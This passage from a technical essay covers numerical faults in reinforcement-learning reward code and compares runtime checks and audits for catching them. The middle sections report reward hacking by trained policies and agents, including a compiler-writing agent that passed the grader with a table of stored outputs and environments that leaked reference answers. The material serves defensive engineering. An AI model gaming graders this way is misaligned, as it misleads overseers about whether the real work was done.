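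An isolated fault can take a long time to spread. A plain policy-gradient method changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. If the parameter is the log-odds of the fault, that effect is q(1 − q)Δ, where q is the probability of the fault and Δ is how much the fault raises the expected reward. The effect is about Δ/1,000,000 when q is one in a million and Δ/4 when q is one half, so learning is about 250,000 times slower at the start. For small q, the time until the fault becomes common is roughly proportional to 1/q, so doubling the rate from one to two in a million takes about half the total time. GRPO makes the update from each hit larger but doesn't make hits more frequent.

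This weakens the argument for isolated faults. A run of ten million episodes may hit a one-in-a-million fault ten times and end before the policy has learned anything from it, even if the optimal policy would produce it 99.8% of the time. But a neural network doesn't learn about each state separately. One update that favours standing still with the motors off also makes similar behaviour more likely, which could greatly shorten the wait. We can't tell from the calculation which effect is larger.

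The same calculation implies that if an isolated fault takes hold, it will do so abruptly, after a long period in which the average reward barely moves. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observed related abrupt changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained policies whose size varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. In five of the nine cases, policies that did well on the flawed reward did badly on the intended one, and in four of those five the change came suddenly at a certain policy size.

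One of the flawed rewards was based on average speed on a motorway instead of journey time. Small policies slowed the traffic a little to let a car merge. Larger policies stopped the merging car on the ramp permanently, which stranded its passengers but kept the other cars moving fast. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every such case.

None of the nine rewards had a numerical fault, and the jumps appeared as policies got larger, not as training went on. But the jumps do show that a test run with a small policy can be free of problems even when the full-sized run will not be. The study also found one software bug, which let some policies in the Atari game Riverraid halt their plane at the start of a level while the simulator kept running. These policies earned a high reward for staying alive without shooting. The paper does not explain the bug's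 cause, so it may or may not have been numerical.

### What training uncovered after the tests

The most direct evidence that training exposes problems earlier checks missed comes from Avalon-M1, a 120-billion-parameter language model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams of agents. The training used 147 environments, each with its own tasks and grading code. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report in *Avalon-M1* that the team audited the environments before launch and kept auditing them during the run, examining between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. By the end, the team had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

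People first discovered many types of fault in these sessions rather than by reading the code. The paper describes the policy as "the most thorough auditor." The most widespread exploitable fault, found in 60 repositories, was that environments revealed the reference answer in some form, for instance in error messages. In 16 repositories, a constant answer earned much of the score.

In one case, a check built in advance failed because it covered only the form of cheating its designers had imagined. The task was to write a C compiler, and the agents could see the programs that would be used for grading. To catch compilers that merely stored the right outputs, the grader also used copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent generated the outputs with an existing compiler and stored them in a table under keys that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all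 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best genuine compiler. After deeper alterations, such as rewriting constants and adding redundant parentheses, the table missed 98.6% of the programs.

It is unclear how far this carries over to numerical faults, because Zarov and colleagues list no category for floating-point exceptions or overflows. Their audits checked for non-finite rewards, but they don't report how many they found. The closest cases are scoring formulas with correct arithmetic and bad incentives, like the walker's state C. In one environment, the task was to write a program that could tell valid cryptographic test cases from invalid ones, and the score multiplied the success rates on the two groups. A constant answer scored zero, as intended, but random guessing got half of each group right and so scored a quarter of the maximum. A simulated guesser would have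 scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution.

The figure of 305 counts fixes rather than exploits, and some of those fixes dealt with crashes and time limits. Zarov and colleagues don't say how many faults the audit before launch had removed, so the share it missed is unknown. The run shows that training uncovered many faults that a serious audit had missed, but it doesn't show that any of them were numerical.

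Singh's audit is a more controlled study of how test data differ from the behaviour that training produces. Its subject is a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent ones. Developers normally test such a simulator by comparing its predictions with recordings it hasn't seen. Singh rebuilt a published simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from ten recorded episodes of walking, and the rebuilt versions predicted held-out recordings accurately. Singh then trained policies inside the rebuilt simulators and ran those policies in a separate physics simulation.

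In a pilot, policies trained in three rebuilt simulators earned between 3.79 and 5.13 in simulation, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the published original. In the physics simulation, all three fell in every one of 80 episodes, while the policy from the original fell in 10%. The three had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy known to walk. The recordings contained no falls and the rebuilt simulators almost never predicted one, so the policies were not penalized for falling during training.

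A second experiment fine-tuned the original simulator on small amounts of new data. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. Singh does not claim to know why. The simulator's uncertainty estimate, which lowers the reward during training, may have penalized walking too heavily. The preregistered main tests of which accuracy measures predict walking were inconclusive, and the study used only one robot and a physics model that its sole author built.

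These errors came from what the network had learned, not from faulty arithmetic. Ordinary tests did work for the one change in numerical precision that the audit included. Rounding the original simulator's weights to 16 bits did no harm, but rounding them to 8 bits more than tripled the one-step prediction error. A test on recordings would therefore have revealed the problem before the policies trained in that copy failed to walk.

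### Finding the faults before training

Better tests are the right response to some numerical faults, because engineers can construct the rare state that triggers the fault instead of waiting for a policy to reach it.

Fuzzing, for example, runs a program on many random or deliberately awkward inputs. A fuzzer that calls the walker's reward function directly, and includes zero among its values for distance and energy, will trigger the faults in states A and B within seconds. A project that fuzzes its reward code with a sanitizer on should therefore catch both before training. The one-in-a-million calculation doesn't apply here, because the fuzzer's inputs don't come from the policy.

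Interval analysis can prove that a fault is impossible by computing with whole ranges of inputs instead of single values. If the code divides distance by energy, and energy lies between 0 and 0.1, the denominator may be zero, so the analysis flags the division. If the engineer changes the denominator to energy + 0.01, it lies between 0.01 and 0.11. With distances of at most 0.2 metres, the quotient can't exceed 20, so the division can't fail or overflow. A run-time check on that line is unnecessary as long as the input ranges hold.

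Those ranges are the weak point because they describe what the engineer believes the simulator can produce. Several of the exploits in the previous section violated such beliefs. Sims's creatures, for example, reached speeds that no one had planned for. A NaN from elsewhere in the program falls outside every range. Interval analysis also raises false alarms when quantities depend on each other. If a robot always uses at least 0.01 units of energy while it moves, a simple analysis that treats movement and energy separately will still warn about movement at zero energy. Interval analysis suits a ten-line reward function much better than a physics engine.

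Fuzzing a reward function on its own has a similar problem, since many of the inputs could never occur. Adding a small constant to the denominator in response to every report may only hide the fault, as with state B. Fuzzing the whole simulator avoids impossible inputs, but the fuzzer then has to find the sequences of actions that lead to faults. If a fault requires one particular action out of ten at each of 20 steps, a random sequence has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of reaching it.

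Testers can replace the random sequences with a policy trained to cause failures. Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent to train a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then tested the conditions it rated most dangerous. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from about 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from about 1,000 to 5 for a simulated car. After 70 minutes of training the network, finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours.

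Uesato and colleagues point out that this speed depends on the weaker agents failing more often and in similar ways. But with a numerical exploit, the early policy usually hits the fault less often than the later one, so its history contains little to learn from.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe a search that doesn't rely on past failures. They observe that a simulator can be accurate on average and still be wrong at one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They prove that finding the policy that exposes the worst error is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. In their experiments, a simulator trained against such a policy had 1.5 to 2.2 times less error in the regions that mattered for control.

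The same idea could work with sanitizers, although Dann and colleagues don't discuss them. An engineer could reward a test policy whenever a check fires, but the reward would be zero until the first hit, so isolated faults would remain hard to find. Rewarding small denominators would guide the policy towards the fault, but only for divisions that the engineer had already identified as risky. Either method requires a second training run. Ordinary training already runs the same code for far more episodes, and it concentrates on the faults that increase reward.

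All of these methods would miss faults like state C, because a fuzzer or a test policy needs an independent way to tell that the reward is too high. Leaving sanitizers on during training doesn't help detect them either.

Tests run before training can also miss these states because the code and the conditions change afterward. During the run, Zarov and colleagues changed the 114 repositories and the shared software that connects the agents to their environments. They also raised the episode time limit as training went on. A counter that can't overflow in a one-hour episode may overflow in a five-hour one, and tests run only before launch cover neither the longer episodes nor the new code.

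## What each check catches and what it costs

A check that stays on during training runs at every step, so its speed matters much more than it would in a test suite. The fastest checks add a few comparisons per step, while the slowest can slow a program by a factor of more than a hundred. But slower checks don't always catch more. For the walker, two well-placed comparisons do better than a sanitizer that repeats every operation at higher precision.

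Researchers measured the slowdowns below on scientific programs, standard benchmarks and sample GPU code, not on reinforcement learning, so they are only a rough guide to the effect on a training run.

The walker from the first section is a convenient test case. Its reward is `min(10.0, distance / energy)`, and it earns 10 in all three faulty states. The quotient is zero divided by zero in state A, a positive number divided by zero in state B, and an absurd but correctly calculated 1000 in state C.

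### Boundary checks

The boundary check in Stable-Baselines3, a wrapper called `VecCheckNan`, detects NaNs and infinities in the actions passed from the policy to the simulator and in the observations and rewards that come back. Its error message shows which side the bad value came from.

Stable-Baselines3 gives no figures for the overhead, but it is probably small. For a robot with 12 motors and 50 sensor readings, the wrapper tests 63 numbers per step, which takes very little computation compared with a physics simulation. If the simulator runs on a GPU, the tests take just as little computation, but the rest of the program may have to wait for the result. An engineer can avoid most of the wait by having the GPU set a flag when it finds a NaN and reading the flag only every hundred steps or so.

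The wrapper misses all three of the walker's faults because the cap turns the NaN, the infinity and the 1000 into 10 before the reward reaches it. The same test would catch states A and B if the engineer applied it one line earlier, to the quotient.

The guard described in *NaN Guard*, from the robot-training library mjlab, checks positions, velocities, accelerations and sensor data for NaNs and infinities after each simulation step. It is useful when the physics engine becomes unstable, but it does not check the reward. The walker's distance and energy are finite in all three states, so the guard would not fire.

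The guard is off by default. When it is on, it also copies the simulation state before every step and keeps the last 100 copies for debugging, which adds more overhead than the tests alone. mjlab describes the overhead as negligible only when the guard is off. The guard stops after its first report, so it can't show whether a fault is becoming more common.

### Range checks

To add a range check to the walker, the engineer needs a limit on its efficiency. Suppose that no honest gait of this robot can reach 20:

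```python
efficiency = distance / energy
if not (-20.0 <= efficiency <= 20.0):
    report(distance, energy, efficiency)
reward = min(10.0, efficiency)
```

This check catches all three states. The infinity and the 1000 are above the limit. The NaN fails both comparisons, and because of the `not`, that failure triggers a report. The more natural test, `if efficiency < -20.0 or efficiency > 20.0`, would miss state A because both comparisons with a NaN are false.

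The reward check has to run before the cap. The cap keeps rewards at or below 10, so a limit of 20 would never trigger a report after it. A limit below 10 could, but it would also reject the occasional legitimate step whose reward the cap is meant to trim.

The two comparisons take almost no computation. Choosing the limits is difficult, and an optimizer can still exploit values within them. For example, a walker that moves only 0.01 metres on 0.001 units of energy has an efficiency of 10, which earns the maximum reward without triggering the check.

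The frictionless spring in the account of Sims's swimmers shows how to set a limit based on physics. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, Euler's method adds 4% per step to the energy of a spring oscillating at 20 radians per second. A check that allows a gain of 1% per step would catch this at once. At 5 radians per second, the gain is only 0.25% per step, so the check would miss this even as the energy grew twelvefold over 1,000 steps. A second limit on the gain over a whole episode would catch the slower spring.

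### Status flags and traps

The processor already detects floating-point exceptions and records them in status flags, which stay set until the program clears them, so checking for exceptions takes very little time. *Spying on the Floating Point Behavior of Existing, Unmodified Scientific Applications* (Dinda, Bernat and Hetland, 2020) presents FPSpy, a monitoring tool with a mode that clears the flags when a thread starts and reads them when it ends. This mode added virtually no running time to the seven scientific applications and two benchmark suites in the study.

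Reward code in C or C++ could do the same at every step by clearing the flags before it calculates the reward and reading them afterwards. This would add only a few instructions per step, although there appears to be no published measurement of the overhead in a training run. It would catch states A and B because the division sets the flag before `min` caps the result. It would miss state C, which sets only the "inexact" flag, because normal walking sets that flag too.

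The flags don't record which instruction raised an exception or how often it happened. When one instruction processes several numbers together, the processor combines their exceptions into a single set of flags. If the code calculates rewards for 4,096 robots at once, a flag can show that at least one calculation divided by zero, but not which robot's.

FPSpy's more detailed mode uses traps, which make the processor interrupt the program at each exception, to record the instruction responsible. FPSpy then lets that instruction finish with the traps off, interrupts the program again and turns them back on. When Dinda and colleagues ignored rounding, this also had virtually no overhead, because the remaining exceptions were rare. When they included rounding, Miniaero, a fluid-flow program, took up to twice as long, even though FPSpy was recording only part of the time. LAMMPS, a molecular simulator,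 took 127 times as long.

The time spent on traps would remain acceptable even if a policy learned to trigger one at every step. Wanninger, Dhiantravan and Dinda (2025) report that delivering one trap to a program on Linux takes 3,800 to 5,600 processor cycles. At 3 gigahertz, the upper figure is about 1.9 microseconds. In one of Singh's training runs, which lasted 205 million steps, one trap per step would add about six and a half minutes, or 13 with FPSpy's second interruption.

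Exception flags and traps both miss a NaN that already exists. Adding 1 to a NaN gives another NaN without raising an exception, and Dinda and colleagues warn that FPSpy's trapping mode can undercount NaNs. If the physics engine returned a NaN for the distance, the walker's division would raise no exception and `min` would still return 10. Exception checks therefore work best with a boundary check on the inputs to the reward code.

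FPSpy needs no changes to the program it monitors. The current version can also watch just one region of a program, according to Prescience Lab's *FPSpy*. But FPSpy switches itself off if the program itself clears the floating-point exception flags. NumPy does this constantly to produce its warnings, so FPSpy is probably of little use for reward code written with NumPy.

### NumPy, PyTorch and JAX

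The equivalent of a trap in NumPy is `np.seterr(all="raise")`, which turns NumPy's warnings into errors, so the walker's program would stop at the division in states A and B. NumPy already reads the flags after each operation to decide whether to warn, so raising an error instead should add no overhead until an exception occurs. The setting has no effect in state C, and Stable-Baselines3 shows that it lets existing NaNs through. It applies to only one Python process, so simulators running in separate processes may each need it.

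The setting also covers single NumPy integers. Multiplying a single 16-bit NumPy score of 32,000 by 3 raises an error, but if the score is in an array, the result wraps around without an error. Vectorized reward code, which handles many robots in one array, therefore has less protection than code that handles one robot at a time.

PyTorch's anomaly detection, enabled with `torch.autograd.set_detect_anomaly(True)`, checks a different part of the loop. It looks for NaNs while PyTorch computes the policy's gradients and reports which operation produced them. It can detect the damage after an infinite reward has turned all the advantages in a GRPO group into NaNs. It can't detect the walker's faults, because a reward of 10 leads to an ordinary update. PyTorch recommends it only for debugging because the extra tests slow training.

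JAX, a numerical library that compiles Python functions for GPUs, has a setting called `jax_debug_nans`. It tests the output of each compiled function and, if it finds a NaN, reruns the function one operation at a time to locate the source. The setting would catch state A, because JAX's `minimum` returns NaN if either argument is NaN. It would miss state B, because the infinity is gone by the time the function returns and the output is an ordinary 10. JAX's `checkify` tool can put tests for NaNs and divisions by zero inside the compiled function, where they would catch both states.

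### Compiler checks for C and C++

Many simulators are written in C++, where the compiler can add the checks. Clang's UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer has separate switches for different faults, and the usual option, `-fsanitize=undefined`, turns on only some of them. The table is based on Clang's current documentation.

| Fault | Switch | Included in `undefined`? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow | `signed-integer-overflow` | yes |
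| Floating-point value too large for an integer type | `float-cast-overflow` | yes |
| Floating-point division by zero | `float-divide-by-zero` | no |
| Unsigned integer overflow | `unsigned-integer-overflow` | no |
| Integer too large for a narrower type | `implicit-integer-truncation` | no |
| Floating-point overflow, or the square root of a negative number | none | no |

With `float-divide-by-zero` on, a C++ version of the walker would produce a report in states A and B. The `float-cast-overflow` check applies only to conversions from floating-point numbers to integers, although its name sounds the most like a test for floating-point overflow.

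Catching the error in the 16-bit collision counter from the first section also requires one of the separate switches. C++ widens 16-bit numbers to 32 bits before it subtracts, so taking 1 from −32,768 correctly gives −32,769. The error occurs when the program truncates the result to 16 bits to store it. The signed-overflow check therefore misses the error, but `implicit-integer-truncation` reports it.

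If a 32-bit unsigned counter holds 3 and the program subtracts 4, the counter wraps around to 4,294,967,295. C++ defines this result, so the sanitizer leaves the check for it out of its usual group, even though a reward that large is clearly a mistake.

Clang's documentation lists a "small runtime cost" for the checks but gives no measurement. By default, the program prints a report when a check fails and continues running, which suits a long training run. The checks cover only code that the engineer can recompile with Clang, which excludes a closed-source physics engine or a Python reward function.

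### Repeating the arithmetic at higher precision

NSan keeps a second copy of every floating-point number, called a shadow, at about twice the precision. It repeats each operation on the shadows and compares the two results when a value leaves a function or goes into memory. By default, it warns if they differ by more than about one part in 100,000. It also warns if a comparison such as x < y gives different answers for the program's numbers and their shadows.

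NSan catches rounding errors that exception checks and simple range checks miss. Suppose a program stores a simulated car's position in single precision, and the car is 100,000 metres from its starting point. Neighbouring numbers at that size are 7.8 millimetres apart. If the car moves 4 millimetres per step, each new position rounds up to the next number, so a reward based on distance counts 7.8 millimetres. At 3.9 millimetres per step, the position rounds back down and the reward is zero. An optimizer could learn to drive at a speed that rounds up. The reward would look plausible and the calculation would raise only the "inexact" exception, but NSan would detect that the distance is 95% too large.

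NSan's slowdown depends heavily on the program's precision. In Courbet's tests, a simple summation took 2.3 times as long with NSan in single precision and 17.2 times as long in double. The shadow of a single-precision number is a double, which the processor handles directly, while the shadow of a double needs 128-bit arithmetic in software. On seven programs from SPECfp2006, a standard benchmark suite, the published run times imply slowdowns from about 10-fold to 135-fold, with a median of 47-fold. Memory use rises fourfold. NSan is still fast for a tool of this kind. FpDebug, an older tool based on the same idea, made the summation 477 times slower.

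NSan does badly on the walker. It reports nothing in state B, because the number and its shadow are both infinite, or in state C, because the arithmetic is accurate. LLVM's *[compiler-rt][nsan] Add support for nan detection* (2024) added a separate `check_nan` setting, but this can still miss state A because NSan tests only values that leave a function or go into memory. If the compiler keeps the quotient inside the function, the only value that leaves is the reward of 10.

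The first section described a version of state B where the energy underflows to zero in single precision. The shadow energy would still be about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a comparison of relative error would catch the fault, but one that also accepts small absolute differences would miss it. NSan lets the user adjust these tolerances.

NSan is now part of LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang. The patch that Song reviewed in *[Clang][Sanitizers] Add numerical sanitizer* (2024) enabled it on Linux only for 64-bit x86 processors. In the current development version, LLVM's *NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp* creates shadows for single, double and extended precision, but not for the 16-bit formats common in machine learning, where rounding errors are largest.

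### Checks on GPUs

Many robot simulators now run on GPUs, which may not have ordinary floating-point traps. Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) note in *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* that AMD's GPUs have them but NVIDIA's don't. Their tool, GPU-FPX, inserts a test after each floating-point instruction in the compiled program, so it works on closed-source libraries. It reports each kind of exception only once per location to avoid flooding the connection to the CPU.

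More than 60% of the 151 GPU programs in the study took less than ten times as long to run with GPU-FPX as without it. Much of the overhead came from preparing each kernel every time the program started it. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because a simulator starts the same kernels at every step.

GPU-FPX can run faster by checking only some kernel launches. On one machine-learning program, checking one launch in 256 cut the running time from 70 minutes to 5 and still found every exception that full checking had found. However, on a set of 12 programs with serious exceptions, checking one launch in 64 missed some exceptions in three programs, though it found at least one in every program.

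Li and colleagues report that NVIDIA follows the 2008 revision of IEEE 754, so on an NVIDIA GPU the walker earns 10 in state A whatever the argument order. In ordinary Python, the result depends on the order. GPU-FPX would flag the divisions in states A and B, and its slower analysis mode can also show where an instruction took in a NaN and returned an ordinary number.

Compiler settings can also create new faults. NVIDIA's fast-math option replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. When Li and colleagues turned it on for a simulation of a heart muscle cell, eight reports of such numbers disappeared and six new divisions by zero appeared. If engineers test a reward function without fast math and then train with fast math on, the training run may divide by zero in states that passed the tests.

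The 2023 version of GPU-FPX handles single and double precision but not 16-bit numbers. *FlowFPX* (Allred, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with GPU-FPX, presents tools for the programming language Julia that record how an exception moves through a program.

### Audits of stored records

An audit can also look for faults in the records of a run, without slowing the simulation at all. For Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues extracted a record of each session, containing every tool result with its reward, every error and the reason the session ended. Each round of the audit then covered four things:

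- violations of rules that should hold throughout the run, such as a NaN or infinite reward, or a session with two final results
- the share of sessions lost to crashes and other infrastructure failures
- signs of known exploits, such as commands that read the grader's files
- large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. The test for NaN and infinite rewards is a boundary check run late, so it would miss the walker's faults for the same reason `VecCheckNan` does. The search for identical scores is more promising, because a walker that stands still for 1,000 steps earns exactly 10,000, and walkers that actually walk would rarely earn the same total twice. In one Avalon-M1 environment, where the task was to write a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 sessions ended with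 a score of exactly 28.74. A program could earn that score by printing "error" for every input.

States B and C would form such a group only if the policy learned to repeat them at every step. If the walker toppled once per episode and otherwise walked normally, its totals would vary as usual. An engineer could still find these faults if the records included distance and energy, because a range check on their quotient works equally well afterwards.

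The main disadvantage is delay, because the optimizer can learn a lot from a faulty reward in the one to three days between rounds. Zarov and colleagues don't report how much staff time or computing the audits took.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a check fires even though the reward was correct. Even rare false alarms are a nuisance in training, because a check that fires wrongly once in a million steps would do so about 205 times in a run of 205 million steps.

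Some infinities are deliberate. A program that searches for the smallest of several numbers may start with infinity as its current best, and a policy may give forbidden actions a score of minus infinity so that their probability is exactly zero. A boundary check on either value would raise a false alarm. Li and colleagues mention another harmless case, where a program divides an ordinary number by infinity and correctly gets zero. But it isn't safe to ignore every infinity that later disappears, because the one in state B also disappears when the cap turns it into 10.

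Exception checks also fire on results that the program throws away. An engineer might try to repair the walker like this, with distance and energy as NumPy arrays:

```python
reward = np.where(energy > 0, distance / energy, 0.0)
```

The reward is now correctly 0 in states A and B, but NumPy calculates the whole division before `np.where` chooses between the two alternatives. The program still divides by zero, and `np.seterr(all="raise")` stops it. The engineer can avoid the false alarm by replacing zeros in the energy array with 1 before dividing, then using `np.where` as before.

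Underflow is usually harmless. For example, a reward of exp(−error²) falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the error grows. At an error of 30, the true value is about 10⁻³⁹¹, which is too small for double precision, so the computer returns 0. The difference is too small to help any optimizer, but `np.seterr(all="raise")` would still stop the program. Dinda and colleagues recorded underflow in three of their seven scientific applications, and caution that an exception doesn't prove the output is wrong. For most reward code, `np.seterr(all="raise", under="ignore")` is a better setting. If an underflowed zero later becomes a denominator, the division still raises an error.

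Integer overflow can be deliberate too. Hash functions and random-number generators often rely on unsigned numbers wrapping around. Clang has an option to ignore a few common forms of deliberate wraparound, such as a loop that counts an unsigned number down past zero.

It can be hard to tell whether an NSan warning is false. In one SPECfp2006 program, NSan warned about a subtraction that lost most of its precision, but the next lines handled the problem by replacing the result with a fixed minimum whenever it was too small. The number of instructions with warnings ranged from none in two of the programs to 1,182 in another. Users can suppress warnings from specific functions or files, but somebody has to read the warnings first.

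Range checks have a problem particular to reinforcement learning, because they can flag a policy for becoming better than the engineer thought possible. In Q\*bert, a limit near the best earlier score would have flagged a genuine record as well as the exploit. The engineer would have had to look at the episode to tell which it was.

### The checks compared

In the table, "no figure" means that the sources above give no measurement.

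| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it misses | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary check on the reward | NaNs and infinities that reach the output | states A, B and C, because the cap hides them | no figure, probably very small |
| mjlab's guard | NaNs and infinities in the physics | states A, B and C, because they arise in the reward code | no figure when on |
| Range check before the cap | states A, B and C | wrong values within the limits | no figure, two comparisons per value |
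| Status flags | states A and B, floating-point overflow | state C, existing NaNs, wrapped integers | virtually none on scientific programs, with one reading per thread |
| Traps, ignoring rounding | states A and B, with the location | state C, existing NaNs, wrapped integers | virtually none on scientific programs; 3,800 to 5,600 cycles per trap |
| NumPy errors | states A and B | state C, existing NaNs, wrapped integer arrays | no figure |
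| PyTorch anomaly detection | NaNs in the policy update | states A, B and C | no figure |
| JAX's `jax_debug_nans` | state A | states B and C | no figure |
| Clang's sanitizer | integer overflow; states A and B with a separate switch | state C, floating-point overflow | "small", no figure |
| NSan | large rounding errors | states B and C, often state A | 2.3 to 17.2 times as long on a summation, about 10 to 135 times on SPECfp2006 |
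| GPU-FPX | states A and B on NVIDIA GPUs | state C, faults in 16-bit numbers | less than 10 times as long for over 60% of 151 GPU programs |
| Audit of stored records | NaN and infinite rewards, suspicious groups of identical scores | capped faults in episodes with varying scores | no slowdown of the simulation, but a delay of one to three days |

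## Choosing which code and which steps to check

A check that makes a program ten times slower rarely makes training ten times slower, because training also spends time on code that the check doesn't touch. Running slow checks on only a random sample of steps reduces the slowdown further. Sampling works well against an exploit that spreads gradually but is likely to miss a single enormous reward, so the fastest checks have to stay on everywhere.

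### The share of time affected

Let w be the share of training time that goes to the checked code, and s the factor by which the check slows that code. The rest of the training takes as long as before, 1 − w, while the checked code takes w·s instead of w. Training therefore takes

1 − w + w·s = 1 + w(s − 1)

times as long. If the check runs on only a share r of the steps, the factor is 1 + r·w(s − 1). The table applies this to reward code that takes 2% of the time and a simulator that takes 60%. The shares are invented, and 47 is NSan's median slowdown on SPECfp2006.

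| Checked code | Share of time (w) | Slowdown (s) | Training time, all steps checked | Training time, 1% of steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | 2% | 10 | 1.18 times | 1.002 times |
| Reward code | 2% | 47 | 1.92 times | 1.009 times |
| Simulator | 60% | 10 | 6.4 times | 1.054 times |
| Simulator | 60% | 47 | 28.6 times | 1.28 times |

A tenfold slowdown of the reward code adds 18% to training time, which many projects could accept at every step. The same slowdown of the simulator makes training take 6.4 times as long, but checking only 1% of the steps reduces the added time to about 5%. To keep the added time within 5% when running NSan on the simulator, the formula gives a sampling rate r of 0.05/27.6, or about one step in 550.

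The formula can badly underestimate the slowdown when simulators wait for each other. Many training programs run simulators in parallel and start the next step only when all have finished. Suppose there are 64, each on its own processor core, and each checks a random 1% of its steps. In 47% of rounds, at least one simulator is running the check and the others wait for it. With the tenfold slowdown, training takes 3.6 times as long instead of 1.05 times. The engineer can avoid this by making one random draw per round to decide whether to check all 64 simulators or none.

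Checking every step often adds little time to language-model training, because generating the text may take most of the time. If a model needs 60 seconds to write an answer and the grader needs 0.1 seconds to mark it, a grader that runs ten times slower adds 1.5%, so there is no need to sample. Sampling would also do more harm, because there are fewer episodes to sample from. With 1,000 answers per update and an exploit in one answer per thousand, a 1% sample would take 100 updates on average to include the exploit once. The overhead is larger if the grader compiles a large program or runs a long simulation, so the engineer should measure w in the training run.

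### How soon a sampled check catches an exploit

If training runs at 100,000 steps a second and an exploit occurs in one step per million, checking every step catches the exploit after 10 seconds on average. Checking a 1% sample takes about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) on average, with a 5% chance of taking more than 50 minutes. If the exploit spreads to a tenth of all steps, the same sample catches it about 100 times a second.

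Seventeen minutes can be a large part of a run. At this speed, one of Singh's runs of 205 million steps would take 34 minutes and contain about 205 faulty steps. A 1% sample would have a 13% chance of missing them all. But an exploit that stays this rare has little effect on the policy, and sampling catches the exploits that matter much sooner because they become more common.

Checking a fraction r of steps catches a fault after an average of 1/r faulty steps, or 100 for a 1% sample, whether those steps occur over an hour or a second. Suppose an exploit doubles in frequency with each update, and an update uses 409,600 steps, as Singh's did. Full checking would typically catch it in the second update, and a 1% sample in about the eighth, when it still affects only one step in 8,000. In general, sampling delays detection of a growing exploit by about log₂(1/r) doublings. For a 1% sample, that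 is 6.6 doublings, or less than half a minute at four seconds per update.

This calculation assumes that each faulty step does only a little damage. Suppose instead that a batch of 4,096 steps contains 4,095 rewards of 2 and one of a million, caused by dividing by a tiny number. Under GRPO's formula, the faulty step gets an advantage of about 64 and every other step about −0.016. That one step has as much weight in the update as all the others together, and the 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. An infinite reward can ruin the whole run.

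The engineer should therefore keep the boundary checks on at every step, along with a range check before any cap. These checks add little overhead and catch both the infinity and the million. Sampling should be reserved for high-overhead tools such as NSan, which check for errors that produce plausible rewards.

### Random steps, episodes or environments

The simplest way to sample is to check every hundredth step, but this can miss a fault permanently. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a loop that contains two checks. A counter that selects every hundredth check would run one of them on every fiftieth pass and never run the other. Similarly, if every training episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, a counter selects the same ten positions in each. It might never select the first step, where the walker is most likely to have moved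 without using any energy.

Liblit and colleagues instead gave every check the same independent chance of running. Drawing a random number for each check could take longer than the check itself, so their program uses a geometric distribution to draw the number of checks to skip, then counts down to the next one it runs. At a rate of 1%, it needs one random number per hundred checks on average. For training, the sampler should have its own random-number generator, because if it shares the simulator's, turning sampling on changes the simulation.

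Counting down to the next check takes time, which can outweigh the time saved by skipping checks. On 13 benchmark programs with memory-safety checks, the benefit varied widely. Compared with running without checks, bh took 2.81 times as long with every check on, 1.30 times as long with one check in 100, and 1.10 times as long with one in 1,000. But go, which plays the board game, took 1.17 times as long with every check on and 1.46 times as long with one in 100, because its checks were so fast that skipping them saved less time than the countdown added. This is another reason to leave a two-comparison range check on permanently.

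Random sampling also lets an engineer estimate how common a fault is. If a 1% sample contains 25 faulty steps, the run contained about 2,500, with a standard error of 500. The error is larger if the faulty steps come in clusters.

For a check that uses one step at a time, sampling individual steps is at least as good as sampling whole episodes, and often much better. If the walker stands still for all 1,000 steps of an episode, a 1% sample of steps is almost certain to include at least one of them. A 1% sample of episodes covers the same number of steps but has only a 1% chance of including that episode, so the first detection would take about 100 such episodes.

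Some errors are visible only over a whole episode, like the slower spring's gradual gain in energy. Similarly, each addition to a single-precision running total can introduce a rounding error of about 6 parts in 100 million, far below NSan's threshold of one part in 100,000. If these errors all go in the same direction, their sum passes the threshold within a few hundred steps, but NSan can detect this only if it has kept its more precise copy of the total since the start of the episode. If it starts mid-episode, it copies a total that is already wrong.

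A third option is to check a fixed group of parallel environments, say 41 out of 4,096, throughout the run. This is easy to set up because those environments can use a separately compiled simulator. But if all environments wait for each other at every step, the checked ones slow down the rest, and sampling saves no time. The group may also be unrepresentative, for instance if the program assigns terrain by environment number and all 41 get flat ground. On a GPU, this option may be unavailable, because one kernel usually computes a step for thousands of environments at once. GPU-FPX samples kernel launches, which in such a simulator amounts to sampling steps.

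### How production software chooses its checks

Software companies have used similar methods for years on finished programs, mostly to find memory errors. Their results are useful for training, but an important difference is that an optimizer, unlike ordinary users, in effect searches for bugs.

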